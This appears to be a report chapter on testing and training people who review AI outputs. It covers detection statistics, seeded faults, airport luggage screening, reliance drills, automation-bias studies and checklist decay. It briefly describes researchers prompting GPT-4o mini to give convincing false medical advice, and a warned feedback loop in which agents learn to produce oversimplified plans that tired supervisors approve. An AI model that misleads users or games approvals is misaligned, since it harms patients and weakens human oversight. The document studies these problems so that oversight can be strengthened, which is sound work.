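Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to their midpoint. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means she flags readily.

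If a reviewer flags 12 of 20 seeded departures and 8 of 100 normal cases, H is 60% and F is 8%, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 and c is 0.58. A colleague with the same d′ and a c of zero would flag about 80% of the departures and 20% of the normal cases. She would look much better at catching departures, but only because she flags more cases of both kinds.

Twenty seeded cases give a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78% for the catch rate and about 1.0 to 2.3 for d′. Testers need more than 90 seeded cases to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points.

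Very easy seeds measure d′ poorly. If the reviewer caught all 20 seeds, z(H) would be infinite, so testers commonly add half a case to each count of flags and one case to each total. With this correction, d′ is about 3.4, but a single miss would lower it to 2.8.

Most of a reviewer's flags can be wrong even when her d′ is decent. If one case in 200 is a departure, 10,000 cases contain 50 departures, and this reviewer flags 30 of them. She also flags 796 of the 9,950 normal cases, so fewer than 4% of her flags are correct.

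### What overall accuracy hides

The same reviewer classifies about 92% of those 10,000 cases correctly. Someone who never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

Accuracy can mislead even when errors are common. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The team included researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short reason. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters and compared it with the answer Sonnet gave by itself. Scaled to 1,000 questions, their percentages give these results:

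| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | Raters right without help | Raters right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a second kind of help, from Google's Gemini, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, while accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have judged the second kind of help an improvement.

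The records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The 36.7% is also not quite a catch rate, because raters who worked alone never saw an answer to reject.

Shi and colleagues also describe two scoring mistakes that nearly changed their results. On one dataset, the unassisted group had about seven raters per question and the assisted groups had about three. Assistance looked harmful when it wasn't, because larger groups vote more accurately. On another dataset, the software that read the answers was too strict about format and discarded 26% of the unassisted answers but almost none from one assisted group.

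A catch rate alone can also mislead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people received AI advice. People kept their first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and 66% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted it. They mostly rejected advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right, and the two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4.

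### When only the criterion changes

Shi and colleagues' raters recognised fewer unsafe plans and more safe ones when they had help. This could happen without any loss of skill at telling the two apart if the help led raters to require more evidence before calling a plan unsafe.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, demonstrate a change of criterion in the opposite direction. Their reviewers were five language models, so the study illustrates the measurement and doesn't show how people would behave. Each model checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review that revealed the problem was always on view. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied only the *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly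 taken. The results come from the version in which the customer reviews did not name the restaurant:

| Procedural trace | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim to have checked one requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

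With a detailed trace, the models became more likely to reject recommendations. They caught slightly more faults but also rejected more of the good recommendations, and accuracy fell by ten points. Their d′ did not fall, so the lower accuracy doesn't indicate a loss of skill. The small changes in d′ mean little, though, because the catch rate was so close to 100%.

The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill, while one with a badly placed criterion may need different instructions about when to flag. In this study, part of the remedy was to label each customer review with the restaurant it described, which cut false alarms in every model.

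The right criterion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are faulty, the detailed trace is worth using only when a missed fault is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one in 200 is faulty, that threshold rises to about 3,000 times.

### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports use seeded cases when they insert fake threats among real luggage. In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife with the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether she caught the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose catch rate is too low must retrain and pass a test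 before returning to work.

In a study at a European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. Signal detection theory also requires counting how many harmless bags each screener stops, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch 100% of the threats.

Small samples would also make individual scores unfair. A screener who really catches 88% of threats would, by chance, score 75% or lower on a set of 20 about 8% of the time. On a set of 100, this would almost never happen.

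Seeds have to look real, or the test measures how well people spot fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's composite images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They saw such problems in 65% of threats placed among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those placed in bags.

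The flaws seem to have inflated catch rates only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to another 83 screeners. Screeners caught threats about 6.5 percentage points more often when the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects. About one image in six had this flaw, so without it the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to catch. This estimate does not account for implausible scenes, which may matter more, because a screener who practises on guns in plain view learns little about finding hidden ones.

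### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for people who use AI. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and checks whether the user follows it. They compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They report no trial of the drills.

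The investigator first decides what kind of mistake to introduce into the model's advice. The mistake should be hard enough to spot that it tests the user, but bad enough that she would have done better without the advice. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to mislead. For example, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false but convincing answer to a medical question, and it named the wrong heart condition.

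The next step is a risk assessment. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it could let false medical advice reach a patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest scheduling drills away from emergencies, letting some doctors suspend them, and keeping them out of live work where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command. After the drill, the investigator corrects any harm and explains the exercise to the user. A user who fails gets a warning the first time and a course if they fail again.

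The proposed scoring is too crude to measure skill. A reviewer passes by reporting every mistake, so one who reported every output would also pass. The result also depends heavily on how many mistakes the drill contains. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes would pass a drill with one mistake 90% of the time, but would pass a drill with five only 59% of the time.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. Investigators therefore need to know how well the user does without advice. A junior doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a model may be relying too much on the model, or she may not know the right diagnosis herself.

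### What a full test would include

Airport screening and reliance drills test whether people catch single faults. A test for departures from validated conditions also has to cover unfamiliar inputs and gradual declines:

| What the testers seed | Example | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|
| An input outside the operating envelope, whether or not the output is wrong | An X-ray from a type of scanner on which nobody tested the model | The reviewer reports that the model may not be valid for this image |
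| A wrong output on an ordinary input | A clear fracture that the software appears to have missed | The reviewer corrects the output |
| A gradual decline | The share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 15% over several hundred cases | The reviewer reports that the model has got worse |

The test also needs long stretches in which nothing changes, because without them testers can't tell a reviewer who detects declines from one who always suspects them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a related method, Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform alongside strong, mediocre and poor AI output.

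People miss more faults when faults are rare, so testers should plant faulty cases about as rarely as real faults occur. This makes testing one person very slow. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day, with one planted fault in every 200, sees one every four days and needs 80 working days to see 20. Twenty reviewers together would see 100 in 20 working days, which is enough for a fair estimate of the group's catch rate but not of any individual's.

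Adding more seeds would speed up the test but could change what it measures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Reviewers who see a seed every hour may likewise become warier of the model than they would be in ordinary work.

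To measure detection delay, testers should start the decline at a random point and count the cases until each reviewer reports it, and the results have to include reviewers who never do. If four of ten reviewers report the decline after an average of 100 cases and the other six have not reported it after 500, the median delay for the whole group is more than 500 cases. Running a cumulative-sum test on the same information, with the same false-alarm rate as the reviewers, would show how much of the delay was avoidable.

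A reviewer may correct a wrong output but blame an unusual patient or her own misreading of earlier cases, rather than the model. Testers can ask for her explanation in her own words. They should also ask after some cases the model got right, so that the question doesn't reveal the fault. The wording matters, because three times as many people in the heart-sound experiment said the tool had become less reliable when the researchers asked directly about changes.

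Testers should follow each report until someone investigates the model or dismisses the problem. Suppose reviewers notice 60 of 100 seeded departures, attribute 30 of them to the model, and report 12, and the hospital investigates 6. The reviewers' catch rate is 60%, but the hospital responds to only 6% of departures. Someone who knows about the test must be ready to stop the hospital from switching off a working model.

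All these measures depend on sound reference answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the same participants, images and AI outputs led to different conclusions when the researchers changed the reference answers. It recommends checking those answers with experts and reporting misses and false alarms separately.

In live work, some of the supposedly normal cases will contain real faults. If three of the example reviewer's eight false alarms turned out to be real faults, her d′ would rise from 1.66 to about 2.0. That figure would be too high unless the testers also looked for faults among the cases she had not flagged.

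### Two standards of success

Judging whether review is good enough requires a standard as well as a measured catch rate. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for human oversight: people and the model together should do better than the model alone, or no worse than people without the model.

In most of the heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the failing tool but worse than people working without it, so the two standards led to opposite conclusions.

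Reviewers can outperform a model more easily as it gets worse. In the last block of that experiment, anyone who contradicted the tool once would have passed. Comparing reviewers with unaided people sets a higher standard when a model fails, but it requires a reliable measure of how well people perform alone. If people lose skill while using the model, that standard falls each year, so an organisation should measure their unaided performance before introducing the model.

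Shi and colleagues compare the combined result with the better of the two sources alone, so the combination must in effect meet both standards. This is a sensible target, but few of the methods they tested for choosing between human and AI answers came close to the possible gain.

The value of review also depends on how often the model fails. In the heart-sound experiment, participants lowered accuracy by about nine points when the tool worked well and raised it by 58 points when the tool was always wrong. If those were the only two conditions, review would improve average accuracy only if the tool was in the always-wrong condition for more than about 13% of cases. A hospital might still want review below that level, because a missed heart condition can do far more harm than a false alarm.

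A review procedure that scores well under validated conditions can do worse after a departure. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In data where the AI was right 77% of the time, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but 11.9 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. If the differences on cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong stayed the same, the overall advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

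Neither of Schlicker and colleagues' standards requires anyone to notice a departure. A doctor who corrected every wrong output without reporting the errors would meet both, and the hospital would keep using a broken tool. An organisation that relies on reviewers for warnings therefore needs a separate target, such as a maximum delay in detecting departures at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### What seeded tests miss

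Testers can only seed faults they have thought of. Before anyone knew that surgical ink caused errors in the melanoma classifier, a tester would have had little reason to add ink to a photograph. Suppose 70% of departures are of kinds that testers foresee, and reviewers catch 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The true catch rate is 45%, but a test using only foreseen kinds would give 60%.

Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't help with this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another. It would be better to have several people design the seeds independently, including some who know the model and some who know the work.

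Some departures are also hard to fake. To imitate EuroSCORE's drift, testers would have to alter predictions for thousands of patients and supply matching outcomes. They could replay old records in a separate exercise, but reviewers would know that no patient's care was at stake.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded cases. A fake record might lack the usual spelling mistakes, or arrive at an odd time. Testers can check for this by editing some cases in the same way without introducing a fault. If reviewers flag these more often than untouched cases, they are probably reacting to the editing.

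Seeds also become less useful as reviewers talk about them, as happens with exam questions. Peh and colleagues describe another problem for any test in which people may use AI. A reviewer could pass each case to a second model and copy its answer, so the test would partly measure that model. They show that this multiplies each item's information about the person by 1 − g/P, where g is the success rate of copying and P is the person's own success rate. If copying catches half the seeds and the reviewer catches 80%, the factor is 0.375, so testers need nearly three times as many seeds for the same precision. They must also remeasure g whenever the second model changes.

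Real departures are the best check on whether the seeded ones are too easy to detect. When an audit of outcomes or a software monitor finds a real departure, the organisation can look back at what reviewers reported at the time. If reviewers caught 60% of seeded departures but reported none of five real ones, the seeded ones were probably too easy, since reviewers with a true catch rate of 60% would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time.

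## Training reviewers to detect departures

An organisation that seeds faulty cases to test its reviewers can also use them for training, as airports do when they tell screeners whether they caught a fake threat. The evidence is stronger for practice with failures than for other kinds of training, but people seem to learn only about the kind of failure they practised on. Researchers have also tried warnings, selected examples and general courses on AI, with mixed results.

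Nearly all of these trials measured whether people catch single wrong outputs, so they give mostly indirect evidence of how well training would help reviewers notice that a model has left its validated operating conditions. Seeing a model's errors may also only make people more suspicious, so that they reject more good outputs along with the bad ones.

### Practising with failures

A laboratory in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft to study practice with failures. An automated aid raised an alarm when something in the life-support system broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates.

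In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on this system. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected faults.

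In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group missed it too. After experiencing one real failure, the warned group did about as well as the trained group, so the benefit of the training was in preparing students for the first failure.

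The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for missing alarms.

Distrusting only the part of a machine that has failed can be sensible, but it can leave reviewers unprepared for other failures. For example, a radiologist who has practised rejecting false prompts may be unprepared for missing ones, which harmed readers' performance in the 2026 mammography experiment. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of every function the aid performs.

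Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the effect lasts within a session. They gave half of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to do so.

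Two hours is short compared with months of clinical work. A later experiment tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had practised with missed faults were still very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test.

More checking does not always help. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the wrong advice at the end. Five of them had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not report what the readings had shown. Experts often detect trouble when what they see differs from what they expected, so trainers could ask reviewers to state their expectations before they look. Nobody seems to have tested this method with AI outputs.

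Neither experiment measured how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so it isn't fully clear how much the training improved their ability to spot errors and how much it just made them more suspicious. In the simulator, though, the readings showed whether a diagnosis was right, so someone who checked them properly had little reason to reject a correct one. Reviewers who have nothing comparable to check might respond to the same training by rejecting more advice, whether or not it is correct.

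The Berlin experiments suggest that training can reduce automation bias, at least for a few hours and for failures like those in the training. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training cannot prevent automation bias, which may be true if "prevent" means eliminate.

### Warnings about error

A warning is much easier to provide than a practice session. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with students and online participants. People judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed a disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples. It was always wrong on the ten samples with one particular 60–40 mix of cells and right on the other 50. Participants then judged 25 more samples without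 the AI.

The table shows how often people misclassified samples of the kind that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
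| 3 (243 people) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but with no AI advice at any point | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

Warnings helped in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. But in the third, which repeated the second with an added control group, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute also recommend emphasising a system's error rate over its accuracy. The first experiment only weakly supports this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings could easily have been due to chance.

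The first experiment provides some evidence that a warning can help people tell wrong recommendations from right ones, as well as make them more suspicious. People who read "20% wrong" rejected 87% of the wrong recommendations and 7% of the correct recommendations on samples with the opposite 60–40 mix. People who read nothing about accuracy rejected 71% and 5%. Based on these averages, the warned group was readier to reject advice (a c of about 0.2, compared with 0.5) but also slightly better at choosing which advice to reject (a d′ of about 2.6, compared with 2.2). The same calculation for the third experiment shows no gain in sensitivity.

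In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who received AI advice said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough for them to tell when it was wrong, and they still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations.

Sessions in the second and third experiments took about 15 minutes, so the results don't show how reviewers respond to a warning they have seen every day for a year. A permanent warning also looks the same before and after a departure. Like the outlier warnings that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested, a message that appears when the hospital changes its scanners would give the reviewer new information.

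### Teaching where a model is weak

A trainer who knows which cases a model gets wrong can show them to reviewers. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have developed an algorithm to help choose the examples. It searches for groups of similar cases on which people would rely on the model too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. People then practise on examples from each group and learn the right answers.

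In a 2023 study, this kind of training made people about 5% more accurate when they used an AI system to spot traffic lights in degraded street photographs. It did not reliably help them answer multiple-choice questions.

Teaching of this kind is meant to improve sensitivity directly, because it shows people when to trust the model as well as when not to. But the algorithm needs cases with known answers, so it can find only the weaknesses that appear in its data. It would have found the melanoma classifier's problem with surgical ink only if the data included enough inked moles. Now that the problem is known, a trainer could show dermatologists the same mole with and without ink, along with the classifier's answer for each. This would prepare them for ink but probably not for other changes, such as a new camera.

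In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju tried to teach people a more general critical attitude by having them debug a model. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answer. After ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants did eight debugging exercises, in which they corrected the highlights, judged whether the AI's answer was right, and then received feedback. All participants then judged ten more reviews.

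Among those who did the debugging, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The researchers also recorded what people did when the AI contradicted their first answer:

| Share who kept their own answer | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| When the AI was right | 62% | 70% |

There was no sign that the debugging exercises helped participants tell good advice from bad. They could barely do so beforehand, and afterwards they rejected more of the good advice but no more of the bad. These changes did not differ reliably from those in the group without debugging practice, so tiredness or chance may explain some of them.

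The exercises may have made the AI seem less accurate than it was. Its answers were wrong in four of the eight exercises, compared with one in five during the main task, and participants already thought it was right only about 58% of the time. Trainers often need to show more failures than reviewers will meet at work, because practice would otherwise take too long. They should then tell reviewers the real error rate.

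The hotel task also differed from the spacecraft simulator in that participants had no good way to check an answer. Showing people that a model can fail helps more when they can check whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Physicians with general AI training

Many professionals will learn about AI from a general course instead of practising with the particular model they review. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

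The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the group that received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been larger for physicians who read the advice.

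Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the general effect of wrong information, not automation bias. They have a good point, since physicians in the other experiment described earlier lost about as much accuracy when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert. The comparison group in the 44-physician trial received good advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of that advice rather than harm done by the errors. The trial would have needed a group with no advice to separate the two effects.

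The objection affects what a course should teach, though a wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally under either explanation. If confident advice from any source can mislead physicians, practice at checking diagnoses against the evidence may help them more than lessons on how language models work.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but 20 hours of instruction did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. Medical schools are also starting to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year students and notes that little research has evaluated such teaching.

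In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the same team then tested help at the moment of decision. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and the recommendations for three cases again contained deliberate errors. The physicians had already been trained in AI, and the trial's registration required at least ten hours of that training. Half of them also received a *nudge*, a prompt meant to steer behaviour without restricting choice. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

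Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The total score combines flawed and sound cases, so it can't show by itself whether the nudge raised sensitivity. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light at least gave physicians evidence about each case.

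The nudge may work less well outside the trial, although Qazi and colleagues describe it as scalable. The researchers planted the errors, and another language model could probably spot many of them because it would not have made them itself. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may share it and show a green light. The same could happen after a change in medical practice that none of the models has learned about. Physicians would also need to keep using the light, since the trial gives no reason to think that any improvement would last without it.

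### Keeping up unaided skill

Training reviewers on a model's failures does little good if they can no longer judge the cases themselves. Their disagreements with the model would also be weaker evidence of whether it had got worse.

A 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. The endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

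Other explanations are harder to dismiss, since the study had no control group. Critics have pointed out that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They also doubt that doctors with decades of experience could lose much skill in three months. Perhaps the doctors could recognise growths as well as ever but had got used to waiting for the software to point them out. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild than a lost habit, which might return after a few unaided sessions. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to keep doing a fixed share of procedures without AI.

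*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides more controlled evidence from the Berlin simulator. It compared aids that did different amounts of the work, and found that people had trouble returning to manual control after using the most highly automated one.

Reviewers may also learn to repeat a model's mistakes. After Vicente and Matute switched off the AI in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The task was easy and they had passed a practice test on it, so they were repeating the AI's error rather than forgetting how to do the task.

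Reviewers who practise without the model's advice need feedback from a source other than the model. Otherwise, they could learn the model's mistakes and become more confident in them. Judging each case before seeing the advice may help to preserve their skill, but they also need to find out whether their first judgments were right.

### A training schedule

The schedule below combines the methods that have the best evidence. Most of that evidence comes from single-session studies of students or online participants, and nobody has tested the whole programme.

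| When | What reviewers do | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the model | Judge a set of cases alone and learn the right answers | Failure practice worked where people could check the aid's advice | Whether this improves detection of departures |
| First sessions with the model | Practise with every known kind of failure, including missing prompts, mixed with sound outputs; learn the real error rate | Berlin experiments, for effects within a session | Whether it works for months, or for new kinds of failure |
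| Same sessions | Study examples of where the model is weak and where its operating envelope ends | Mozannar and colleagues, for weak spots in one of two tasks | Teaching the limits of the envelope |
| Same sessions | Work through runs in which the model sometimes gets worse at a random point and sometimes doesn't, then learn when the change began | Massey and Wu's students improved over their first few series of balls | Any use with real reviewers and models |
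| When the scanner, software or patients change | Read a short notice of what changed and which errors to expect, then practise on examples | Case-specific warnings helped in experiments | Notices about a change affecting many cases |
| At regular intervals | Judge some cases without the model and receive independent feedback | Possible loss of skill in the colonoscopy study | How many cases, how often, and whether they prevent the loss |

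Training should include practice runs in which the model's performance doesn't decline, because a reviewer who always sees a failing model will learn to report a failure every time. Trainers should also hold back at least one kind of failure for the final test. If a reviewer catches the kinds she practised on but misses the new one, the organisation shouldn't expect her to recognise a departure that nobody foresaw.

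No trial shows how often reviewers need to repeat the training. An organisation could start with a refresher every six months, which is a guess, and test reviewers on a few seeded cases each month. If the group's catch rate falls well before the next refresher is due, the interval is too long. If the false-alarm rate rises along with the catch rate after each refresher, the course is probably making reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling good outputs from bad.

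## Keeping review from turning into box-ticking

Reviewers who know how a model fails can still stop looking for its failures once review becomes routine. The job encourages this. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output will find, at best, one fault every ten hours on average. A colleague who spends 20 seconds on each gets through the same 200 in 67 minutes, and would be right about 199 of them even by accepting every one. A reviewer who flags an output has to write a report and perhaps defend it, and may never hear what happened next. The software records 200 completed reviews for both, so a manager who looks only at completion will think the colleague is nine times as productive.

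Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar decay among people who supervise AI agents. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not measure one. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour confident, oversimplified plans that are even easier to approve.

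### Checklists in cockpits and operating theatres

In August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth, killing 14 people. The crew had not extended the flaps, although their checklist had an item for them. When the flight engineer read out the item, the first officer gave the usual reply, that the flaps were at 15 degrees and the indicator light was green.

Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener discussed this accident in a 1990 NASA study of airline checklists. They argued that a pilot who has run the same check hundreds of times tends to see what he expects to see. They advised crews to answer with the actual setting instead of "set" or "checked". That is sensible, but the first officer in Dallas did name a setting, and it was routine enough that he could give it from habit.

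There is better data from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. When Ontario's hospitals later adopted surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of them in the three months before and after the change. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

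Researchers disagree about why. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason was that staff were not using the checklist, even though their hospitals reported that they were. Levy and colleagues (2012) had found this problem elsewhere when they watched 142 children's operations at one hospital. Its records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checklist every time, but on average the teams carried out 4 of its 13 items, and no team carried out all of them.

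The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to. Ontario's death rate started at less than half that of the eight hospitals, so it had less room to fall. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of its improvement. The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval excluded a halving of deaths but allowed for a drop of up to 20% in the odds of dying. In a later Norwegian trial, which randomised the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A surgical checklist can probably help a lot when teams carry it out, but requiring them to record its use doesn't make them carry it out.

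The case for checklists is strong where people know the right steps but forget them under pressure. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% from memory. Someone had foreseen each of those steps and written it down. A checklist can likewise remind a hospital to test its AI model when it buys a scanner, but it helps much less with a departure from the model's validated conditions that nobody has foreseen.

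### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode about half of their alerts, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. So a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, but doctors who get used to dismissing useless alerts also dismiss some that matter.

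Repetition seems to be a major reason reviewers stop paying attention to prompts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeats about the same patient, but found no evidence that overall workload had an effect. After reviewers miss a departure from validated conditions, a hospital might make them confirm on every case that they have considered whether the model is valid. This would be the worst kind of prompt, because it would be the same each time and the right answer would almost always be yes.

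### A checklist for distribution shift

The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues contains a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Most come with separate instructions for a hospital committee and for frontline clinicians. The clinicians' items differ a good deal in what it takes to answer them:

| What clinicians should flag or do | What they need in order to answer | Could anyone show that "nothing to report" was wrong? |
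|---|---|---|
| Changes in how staff acquire data, such as a new scanner | A fact | Yes, from equipment records |
| New record templates and other changes in documentation | A fact | Yes, from the software's change history |
| A model that systematically over- or underpredicts risk | Outcomes for many patients | Yes, but only with those outcomes |
| Outputs that seem "less sensible" in a new setting | A judgement | Rarely |
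| "Subtle changes" in practice that may affect a model | A judgement, and knowledge of the model | Usually only after harm |
| Staying vigilant for cognitive biases | Nothing anyone can observe | No |

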